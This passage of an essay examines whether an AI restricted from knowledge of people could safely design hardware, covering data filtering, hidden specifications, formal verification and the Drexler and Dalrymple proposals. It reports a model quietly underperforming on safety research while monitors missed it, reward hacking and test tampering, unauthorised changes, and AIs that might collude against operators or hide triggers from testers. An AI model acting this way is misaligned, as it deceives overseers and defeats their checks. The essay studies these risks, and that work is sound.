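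Removing knowledge after training works much less well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of further training undid the removal. This can happen even when nobody is trying to restore the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues suppressed knowledge in trained models and then trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly stopped working. A designer that learned from its experiments might recover removed knowledge in the same way, so this proposal needs a designer that never acquired the knowledge in the first place.

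Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They removed medicine while trying to keep biology, which is a demanding test because the subjects overlap. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss elsewhere. By their measure, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The effect of filtering tokens grew with the size of the model.

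That factor is less reassuring for a very large model. If it stayed at 7,000, a designer trained with 10²⁷ operations would learn as much about the filtered subject as an ordinary model trained with about 1.4 × 10²³, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had learned a fair amount about people. If the factor kept growing with scale, the designer would learn less, but nobody has shown that it does so for models anywhere near this size.

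People could also make it harder for a model to learn what was left out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

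Knowledge of medicine and biological weapons is easier to filter out of training data than knowledge of people. Most documents don't mention viruses, but even a report on a bridge mentions its users, its budget and the official who approved it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Knowledge of people is broad, but the behaviours people most want to prevent, such as misleading a reviewer, are narrow.

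Filters also miss some unwanted documents and remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of its target documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. If a training set contained a trillion words about people, such a filter would still leave 20 billion. The paper favours methods that steer unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that developers can later delete, and reports that these methods still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful material.

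A model can learn from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, and it still picked up some basic French. Models can also combine hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. The results were unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated facts. The model also already knew about Paris from its earlier training. A designer that had never heard of Paris could have worked out the city's position but not that people live there.

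The most important result for this proposal comes from a different test, in which O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' memory but had not removed their ability to use those facts when somebody supplied them. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a subject, did block this ability, but it stopped working after further training on the subject. The restricted designer is always supplied with facts in this way, because it is given the specification.

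### What a specification gives away

A designer can infer from a requirement to resist jamming or tampering that something may try to jam or tamper. The table uses a short specification, with invented figures, for a sealed device that monitors a cable in a data centre. It shows what a capable reader could infer from each line, how people could reword the line to hide this, and what drawbacks the rewording would have.

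| Requirement | What it suggests | Rewording | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works between 10 and 35 °C | Something keeps the surroundings at a steady temperature | Works between −40 and 85 °C | More expensive parts and fewer to choose from |
| Works under 10 watts of radio noise at the frequency that disrupts it most | Something studies the device and chooses the frequency | Works under 10 watts in each of 10,000 frequency bands at once | Shielding against 100,000 watts in total |
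| Erases its memory within a millisecond if anything drills through the case | The memory is valuable, and something with tools wants it | Erases its memory whenever the pressure inside changes by 1% | Leaking seals erase memories for no reason |
| Leaks less than 1 kilobit of data per second | Something is listening | Gives off almost no radio waves, sound or vibration | No cooling fans, even if their noise carries no data |

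Suppose the designer initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something nearby is choosing its actions to defeat the device. Suppose also that such an opponent would make the noise requirement 20 times as likely to appear in a specification, the drilling requirement 50 times and the leakage requirement 10 times. If these clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 10,000 and raise the probability to about 91%. If people reword the noise and leakage requirements so that they are no longer evidence of an opponent, only the factor of 50 remains and the probability is about 5%. To lower it further, they have to disguise the drilling requirement too.

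That last disguise does the most harm, because it weakens the device. If the seals failed in 1% of 100,000 devices each year, 1,000 devices a year would erase themselves by accident. An owner could also put the device in a pressurised chamber before drilling, so that the pressure inside never changed. A designer who knew what the pressure sensor was for might have thought of this, but one who believed that it guarded against leaks would have no reason to.

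Knowing that there is an opponent is not very dangerous in itself. A chess program searches for its opponent's best replies without a model of people. People can give the designer the min-max problem openly, and probably should, because otherwise the hardware will be worse. The danger is greater if the designer infers that whoever wrote the specification resembles the opponent, has aims of its own and will read the design, because the designer would then have somebody to influence. This inference is not in any of the table's four lines, but an AI that knew game theory might consider it.

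People might use a cover story, such as that the noise comes from lightning. The designer would then prepare for lightning, whose noise isn't aimed at the frequency where it would do the most harm. False information can also reveal more than it hides. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately wrong documents about biological threats, and those models often then scored higher on questions about the subject. They suspected that even wrong documents had made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

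People could also hide the real specification among 19 invented ones. If the designer could not tell them apart, it would have only a 5% chance of guessing which was real. But it would have to do 20 times the work, and people would have to invent 19 machines that seemed equally worth building.

Revisions make concealment harder. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that thought only about small physical structures would depend on a human operator whenever something unexpected happened. People could interpret what happened and send back a new requirement in physical terms, but each requirement is another clue to what they are concealing. Drexler's rule of starting every task from a saved copy helps, because the designer forgets the earlier drafts, but the final draft still contains everything people added. By the fiftieth round of experiments, it might describe the hardware's surroundings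 very thoroughly.

### General models and perceived purpose

AI has become much better at invention since Ngo and Yudkowsky spoke. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to a hard question. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is some evidence that AI can invent new concepts, although a mathematical construction does not have to work as a machine.

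The major proofs of 2026 are limited evidence about a restricted designer, because most came from general models trained on text about people as well as mathematics. Their success does not show whether a model could have produced the same proofs without the text about people. Developers could test this by training two models of the same size, one on everything and one with text about people filtered out, and comparing them on engineering problems. A small difference would be good evidence for Ngo's view. Developers would also have to check how quickly the filtered model learned about people from a few hints, since Yudkowsky's claim is about how close the ability to do engineering is to the ability to model people.

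If developers use a general model instead, they have to hide the hardware's purpose from it and rely on it not to reason strategically. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, shows why hiding the purpose matters. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

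The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

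People who ask an AI to design a machine to melt the world's GPUs should expect it to have serious doubts. This is an argument for using a designer that knows nothing about people, because it could not object to a purpose it had no way of understanding. But an AI that knows about people and receives only a list of tolerances may guess the purpose, rightly or wrongly, and quietly do worse work as a result. Its developers would find this hard to notice in a design for a machine that nobody has built before.

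## Checking a design that people could not have produced

Suppose the designer works honestly and does not guess what the hardware is for. People then receive a blueprint that no human engineer could have drawn. The fourth premise is that they can tell whether to build from it.

Engineers split this job into *verification*, which checks the design against the specification, S, and *validation*, which checks that the specification achieves the requirement, R. The braking system of the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw worked as specified, so it would have passed verification, but it would have failed validation because S did not make the aircraft brake soon enough in that weather.

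The proposal needs verification because people otherwise have no protection against a designer that makes a mistake or hides something harmful in the blueprint. It also needs validation because they could follow the blueprint perfectly and still build the wrong machine. The designer can help with verification by supplying a proof or a list of measurements to make, but it can't do much to help with validation because people have deliberately not told it what R is.

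### The air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In his essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check the output of any AI capable of a pivotal act. Such an AI considers options that people never think of, and its output takes effect through a world they only partly understand. If people could foresee all the effects of its plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. They could not foresee all the effects of a plan even if it came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them. He therefore counts an output that people could check and then use to save the world as another kind of weak pivotal act, which he thinks does not exist.

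Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct plans for an air conditioner. That person could not work out from the plans why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a superintelligence could manipulate people by methods they would not understand even if they saw them, but it applies at least as well to an AI's blueprint.

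But the medieval reader could have somebody build the machine and then hold a hand in front of it. That would verify a specification for cold air, and it takes no knowledge of physics. The reader could not foresee everything else the machine might do. Many early refrigerators used sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are poisonous if they leak. Around 1930 manufacturers began to replace these with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed much safer. The engineers who chose them understood refrigeration very well, but chemists did not work out until 1974 that the new gases could destroy the ozone layer.

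Modern buyers can also miss a fault in an ordinary household product. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* says that a portable air conditioner, apparently the top-rated new model on Amazon, cools the space in front of it while drawing hot outdoor air into the rest of the house. The essay may exaggerate the fault, since machines of this kind usually still cool a house, only less efficiently. But a buyer who just sits in front of the machine and feels cold air hasn't tested how well it cools the house.

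Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that people must understand a design to check it. This is plausible if they have to check every effect the design will have on the world, but it is false for many narrower questions, including some very hard ones.

### Checking without understanding

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example of a problem whose answers are easy to check. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and with three billion users, the number of groups has more than 2,200 digits. But a computer can check a proposed list by looking up only 44,850 pairs, so it does not matter how the list's author found it or whether the author is trustworthy.

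Mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way with Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. They write the theorem as code, along with a proof detailed enough for a computer to follow. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if even one step fails. The kernel has to check only the steps in the written proof, not the countless others that the mathematician may have had to choose among.

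In November 2026 Lean accepted a proof that nobody had followed. The theorem concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, then

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 30 rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.7 × 10³² products. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in some tens of thousands of operations. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

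Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) states the result for a table with *n* rows: the permanent needs at least

2^(*k* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant *k*. The paper is 70 pages long and the Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. When Anthropic released them, no human mathematician had checked the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that Lean certifies such proofs well beyond the standard that journals normally demand. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

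The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is less comfortable with this kind of knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied a proof and convinced himself. This is a serious complaint for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true. It matters less to someone who only needs to know that a component will work, and engineers routinely rely on instruments they could not build themselves. So people can sometimes check what they don't understand, but they still have to understand what the checker tests.

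### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, shows how easy it is to get the statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The post gives a version in code that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

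People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a correct proof of something nobody wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so. The gap can also be small. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation of a famous conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

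A theorem's statement is usually much less work to read than its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, while the theorem takes two. Somebody who read 500 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need 13 years to finish the proof. Other statements are longer. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

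The specification of a decisive technology would be more like the second case. It would have to define a GPU, a failure and a safe residue, and each definition might take pages. Even if people could not read a blueprint with a trillion atoms, they might be able to read 5,600 lines about what the technology has to do, especially if they had written those lines themselves.

### From a proof to a machine

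A design for a physical machine can't have a complete proof of the kind that Lean accepts. Suppose that D is the design and M is a model of matter, including the surroundings in which the machine will work. The designer could prove

M, D ⊢ S

which means that a machine built to the design meets the specification if the model is right. People would then need their own argument that W, S ⊢ R. A proof checker could go over both arguments, as long as somebody had written them formally. It could not establish that M and W are true, or that the factory built what the blueprint shows.

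Small errors in a model of matter can have large effects. Suppose that a molecular machine has to fall apart after 30 days, and that it does so when one chemical bond breaks. The rate at which heat breaks such a bond is roughly proportional to

exp(−E / kT)

where E is the energy needed to break it, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. If the model is wrong about E by 0.1 electronvolts, which is an ordinary error for the approximate calculations that chemists commonly use, the rate is wrong by a factor of about 49. The machine might fall apart after 15 hours or last for four years. Lean could accept a perfectly valid proof that it lasts 30 days.

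People could ask for a proof that covers every value of E within 0.1 electronvolts of the estimate. That tolerance is sensible, and a designer might meet it with a different mechanism whose lifetime depends less on one bond. But somebody has to know how wrong the model could be and include in it every effect that matters, even ones as unexpected as those in Thompson's circuit. Some researchers hope to write formal models of the world that include people as well as matter, as the next section discusses.

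The comparison with mathematics therefore weakens Yudkowsky's objection but does not remove it. People could verify a great deal about a design they did not understand, but the unforeseen effects that worry him lie mainly in M and W, which no proof checker can test.

### How AI does when people write the specification

AI has already done large engineering jobs for which people could supply an exact test. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun already had a large collection of tests, mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages it runs, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one. Where the tests left something out, an engineer could run the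 old program, which was a more complete specification than most, and see what it did.

AI does worse with the kind of instructions that clients usually give. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so one of the strongest public models still failed on most projects of this kind.

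The comparison can't show that the specification makes the difference. Bun is a single project that its programmer thought worth writing about, whereas the index is an average. AI is also better at code than at animation, and passing tests is a different standard from satisfying a judge. To measure what an exact specification adds, researchers would have to give the same jobs to the same model twice, once with the client's brief and once with a full specification and tests.

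The improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% is more informative. The briefs did not become more precise in that year, so the models must have improved at the work, at filling in what clients leave out, or at both. A restricted designer could improve only at the work, because filling in the gaps requires knowledge of clients.

The evidence on hardware is thinner. In *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), Pinckney and colleagues gave language models 783 problems in designing and checking chips, many of them with written requirements and automatic tests. On problems that involved writing chip code, no model got more than 34% right at the first attempt. Those models are now well out of date, but the result illustrates that an exact test can catch a model's failures without giving it the skill it lacks.

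A narrower system has produced working radio-frequency circuits that people do not understand. Karahan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip would respond to radio signals. They then specified the response they wanted and had a program search for a pattern that would produce it, a method called inverse design. The patterns look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said that people cannot really understand them, though they can work better than conventional ones. His team had some of the circuits manufactured and measured how they performed.

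This is probably the closest existing example of what the proposal needs. The network learned from simulated metal patterns and had no information about people, and the engineers checked its work by measurement. But they could describe everything they wanted from a circuit as a set of curves, and a circuit that failed would have wasted only time and money.

### Passing the test without doing the task

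A design can pass every test and still not do what its owners wanted. This can happen through *reward hacking*, in which an AI exploits the way its work is scored. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set, mostly software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. A restricted designer would be in the same position, since it would know from S exactly what its design has to satisfy.

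*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the same tendency more directly. It changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set. Both models are old and rates vary widely between tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to how a future designer would behave. But they show that a model capable of good work can still take a shortcut. The 2026 office tests in the section on side effects found a related problem, in which some models reached the user's goal but made unauthorised changes on the way.

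When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had done what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. Developers can make some use of a model's ability to recognize what users intend, for instance by training it to act on that. They could not do this with a restricted designer, whose only information about the user's intentions is the specification.

Gaps in a specification matter more when the designer is more capable, because it examines more designs. Suppose one design in a million passes every check without doing what people want. A designer that examines a thousand designs has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a designer that examines ten million will almost certainly find one.

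Good designs may also be rarer than bad ones that pass the checks. Suppose one design in a million passes without doing what people want. On an easy task, where one design in a thousand passes by doing what people want, good designs would be a thousand times as common as bad ones that pass. On a task where only one in ten million does, the bad ones would outnumber the good ones by ten to one, and a designer that returns the first passing design it finds would probably return a bad one. People would use a superhuman designer because good designs are too rare for human engineers to find. Adding checks helps if they eliminate a larger share of the bad designs than of the good ones, but people can only add the checks they think of.

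### Prototypes and independent checks

People can rely less on a single proof or simulation by having someone else repeat it. After an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland posted the results of independent checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that two separately written kernels accepted it. One kernel also confirmed that the five main theorems matched a separate statement of what the proof had to establish. Using two kernels helps because Lean has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through, and separately written kernels are unlikely to share such a bug.

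For a physical design, separate teams could simulate the machine with different approximations. If one method predicts that the machine will last 30 days and the other predicts four years, people know they need an experiment. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it is in mathematics, because both might leave out the same effect.

People could also ask a second AI to look for faults. Yudkowsky objects in the MIRI essay that two sufficiently intelligent AIs might cooperate against their operators. The designer could hide an offer in its blueprint that only the checker would notice, such as a share of whatever the designer gained. Such a bargain requires both AIs to reason about each other, which a restricted designer should not be doing. A proof checker is safer still, because it has no aims that a bargain could serve. People should therefore use a simple program wherever it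 can do the checking.

Before building anything, engineers could read whatever parts of the plans and software they can follow. They could then build prototypes to test M and the factory directly. A prototype would quickly show whether the machine in the earlier example lasts 30 days or 15 hours. But testing for rare failures can require an impossible number of machines. If *n* trials produce no failures, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The self-copying machines in the section on side effects needed a counter that failed in at most one in 100 trillion copies. To confirm that by testing alone, people would have to watch 300 trillion copies, hundreds of times as many as they meant to release.

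People could instead give each machine two counters and have it stop when either reaches the limit. If each counter fails in one of every ten million copies, and the failures are independent, both fail in one of every 100 trillion copies. People could test each counter with 30 million copies, which is far more practical. But the estimate would depend on the failures being independent, and heat or radiation might damage both counters at once.

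Testing prototypes offers less protection against a design meant to deceive the testers. A machine could behave perfectly in the laboratory and do something else after its fortieth generation, or in air that contains traces of a particular chemical. An AI that understood its testers would know what to hide from them. An AI that knows nothing about people is less likely to plan this, but a machine can also contain such a trigger by accident, and the tests would miss that too.

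The staged releases described in the section on deployment conditions are still the best way to find errors in W, but they take time. Pfizer aimed to produce a batch of its Covid-19 vaccine in 8 weeks, down from 15. If each new version of a molecular machine took 8 weeks to make and test, people could try 13 versions in two years but only one in three months.

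## Keeping the strategic model in a separate system

People who use a restricted AI to design hardware have to work out for themselves how owners, rivals and bystanders will react to the hardware. A second AI with a strategic model could help them, while the AI that designs the hardware would still receive only an engineering problem.

Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, a software engineer, have each proposed arrangements that could work this way. Drexler relies on AI systems that criticise one another's work, and Dalrymple relies on proofs about a written model of the world. Neither proposal requires the designer to be ignorant of people.

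### Drexler's division by role

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes an arrangement in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a budget and a schedule. People make the choices, with help from the critics. He takes the pattern from language models, which can produce many different answers to one request, most of which the user throws away. Each plan is a document that other systems must be able to follow, so people have good reason to reject one that is badly explained.

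Drexler divides the work into roles and allows that very capable models could fill any or all of them. His 2015 scheme kept facts about the world out of the designer, but in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that a system can know a great deal and still keep to a narrow task. A translation program, for example, can get better at translating by learning more about the world.

Drexler put a version of this to Yudkowsky, who asked how such limited systems would help anyone stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that they could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which one team attacks what another has built. People would use them to build "the physical basis for a defensively stable world". The defenders would move first, gather as many resources as they needed and restrict what later adversaries could obtain,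 so that a powerful AI could do little, whatever it planned.

Drexler does not say what hardware this would take. Restricting adversaries' resources sounds much like limiting their AI chips, and he accepts that the necessary coordination between people may be difficult. Rivals who saw somebody gathering enormous resources for defence might also mistake it for preparation to attack. A commenter added that less careful developers would probably build a single integrated AI first unless the careful ones had about 100 times the resources.

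### One design task from start to finish

*Reframing Superintelligence* includes a pipeline for engineering design. The example below adds to this pipeline the strategic planner and attacking team from Drexler's reply to Yudkowsky. Suppose several governments want to check that data centres are keeping to a treaty limit on AI training.

1. A planning system offers them options, such as satellites, resident inspectors or sealed monitors on network cables, with the costs, benefits and risks of each. They choose the monitors.
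2. A second system discusses the device with them in ordinary language and sketches, and writes an informal description.
3. A third system turns the description into a technical specification with temperatures, power limits and error rates. The governments' engineers revise it several times.
4. Design systems generate candidates, simulate them and score them against the specification. They save useful parts in a shared library.
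5. An attacking team tries to defeat the best candidates. It finds that an owner could heat the monitor until its clock drifts and the records no longer match. Engineers add a limit on clock drift at high temperatures, and the design systems try again.
6. The governments compare the surviving designs, install a few monitors and use what goes wrong to improve the next ones.

The design systems in the fourth step receive only physical requirements, so they could be restricted designers. Most of the strategic knowledge is in the first and fifth steps.

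Knowledge of people is also useful in the second and third. Drexler would give the systems there a model of what people tend to approve of, so they can raise concerns nobody has mentioned. Such a system might flag what would happen to a hospital's records if a faulty monitor cut off the data centre, which a restricted designer could never do.

The planning system in the first step could do harm by steering its clients. Drexler's remedy is to change what developers reward it for. If they reward it for results, its score is roughly

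probability that people follow the advice × value of the outcome if they do

Suppose a plan is worth 10, and people follow an honest description of it 40% of the time and a misleading one 90% of the time. If the advice is scored by its expected value, the misleading description raises the score from 4 to 9. Drexler would score the advice only by the value of the outcome if people follow it. Both descriptions then score 10, so misleading people doesn't raise the score.

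This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but developers still have to evaluate strategies that nobody has tried. If they ask human judges, persuasive descriptions will score well again. Drexler also warns that when AI developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones.

He expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves because strategy rarely has to be decided quickly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very quick responses. If time is short, he suggests, a leader can scan a list of excellent options and choose by instinct. Instinct might be enough for choosing between good options, but it is a poor way to approve a technology that can be used only once.

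### A model of the world that people can read

Dalrymple wants a proof because critics can miss things. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad, he asked how an AI could help people end the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks of its own. In his design, planning is separate both from acting and from learning about the world and what people want. The AI plans with a model of the world that people have read and understood.

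Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a wider family of such proposals. Each has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's output affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the output meets the safety specification if the world model is right

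The safety specification concerns outcomes, so it is closer to the requirement, R, than to the description of hardware that a restricted designer receives. If D is the design and W now includes the physics, the AI has to prove

W, D ⊢ R

With a restricted designer, people have to supply the second half of this argument, which goes from the hardware's behaviour to its effect on the world. Here the AI supplies the whole argument, and people supply W and R.

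Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explains how AI could also help write the safety specification and the world model. Developers would adapt several copies of a leading model. One would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and draft changes to the specification. Others would talk to scientists, read papers or analyse data, and draft changes to the world model. People would review every change. Dalrymple would limit these drafting systems to roughly human ability, but the AI that searches for proofs and the one that acts could be far more capable. A small verified program would check each proof, and nobody would deploy a system without a proof. He calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

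### Adversaries in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, since an accurate one would amount to an AGI. They suggest instead listing what each person might do, without assigning probabilities. The proof then has to cover every listed action. This extends the min-max treatment of physical attacks to human choices in general.

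For example, the strategic model might list three actions a data centre's owner could take: cooperate, move the chips underground, or cut the power to a monitor. A design passes only if the result is acceptable in all three cases. If the owner does something that is not on the list, such as bribing an inspector, the proof that the result is acceptable does not apply.

People can also give a range of probabilities. Suppose the world model puts the chance that a rival government answers the GPU-melting machines with a nuclear strike between 0 and 5%. If the safety specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a war, the proof has to hold at 5%, and it will fail however much the machines are improved. Somebody would have to lower the top of the range to 0.01%, which is a judgement about the rival government that a proof checker cannot verify.

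The ranges have to be wide enough to include what will happen but narrow enough for some design to pass. A commenter who summarised the plan thought that much of the difficulty lay in setting these ranges, and that if the method works, there should be a small example that shows it. The commenter reported that Dalrymple agreed such an example should be possible and said it was on his list.

### Side effects and who approves them

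Dalrymple gives an example of a safety specification, which says in words that

P(somebody is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

This test measures side effects against a baseline of inaction, which gives strange results for a pivotal act. The GPU-melting machines would normally fail, because they would almost certainly harm somebody, such as a hospital patient. But if the world model predicts that an AI will kill everyone unless the machines are built, nobody counts as newly harmed, and any machine passes, however destructive. The GPU-melting machines would pass if the predicted chance of that disaster were above 99.99%, and fail if it were 99%.

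Dalrymple meant the formula only as an illustration, and people could write a better one. But any formula that uses inaction as its baseline would still require a forecast of the AI race.

His open agency architecture does offer a way to find side effects that people have overlooked. Some of its AI systems would search for futures that satisfy everything in the current specification but that people would probably hate. In one such future, the chips might be gone and the water still running, but nobody could be paid. People would then add payment systems to the specification. In Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump story, the user discovers a similar omission only after the gas main has exploded.

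In the architecture, a program looks for a policy that could not be made better for one group without making it worse for another. Representatives of the people affected would have to approve that policy. They would receive reports on it and on what will probably happen without it, then decide by weighted majority vote or another rule they prefer.

The hard question for a decisive technology is which governments get a vote. Those without one appear in the world model as possible adversaries. If every powerful government has a vote and approves, they have already reached much of the agreement that would make a forceful pivotal act unnecessary. If some are left out, a review on this scale would probably alert them to the plan, and they could race to build the technology first or sabotage the plan.

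### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been testing parts of Dalrymple's plan since mid-2024. It has committed £59 million to the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

The 2024 thesis behind the programme had a strategic aim as well as a technical one. Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists around the world that AI could defend humanity against rogue AIs in less than 15 years, even if people used the most powerful systems only with quantitative safety guarantees. He also wanted to show that this slower route would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified model, each leading developer would then have reason to stay on it as long as the others did.

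AI improved too quickly for this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to create. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

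In 2026 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. One hypothesis was that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved it. In a revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

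Its results so far are mostly foundational. The theory teams' task was to write a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some of these projects as closed and others as active. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its call for cybersecurity proposals had one track for teams that build verified components and another for adversarial evaluation, a role similar to that of Drexler's attacking team.

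There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann reports that in an earlier American military programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But software is the easiest case for a world model, because engineers can describe a computer exactly. Ammann's long list of possible applications includes epidemics, airspace and power grids, but not how governments or rival AI developers would respond to a new technology.

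The original plan needed every leading developer to be patient for up to 15 years, but its main political assumption failed within about two. The new aim is closer to Drexler's defences than to a pivotal act, because verified firewalls make attacks harder without requiring anyone to stop building AI.

### Whether the systems would cooperate against people

Yudkowsky's main objection to separate systems is that AIs that think about one another may stop checking one another. If 20 AIs are all much smarter than their operators, and all of them would do better by cooperating than by informing on each other, he considers it hubris to think that the operators could get them to inform. The AIs might not even need to communicate, since each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate and join them if the chance was high enough.

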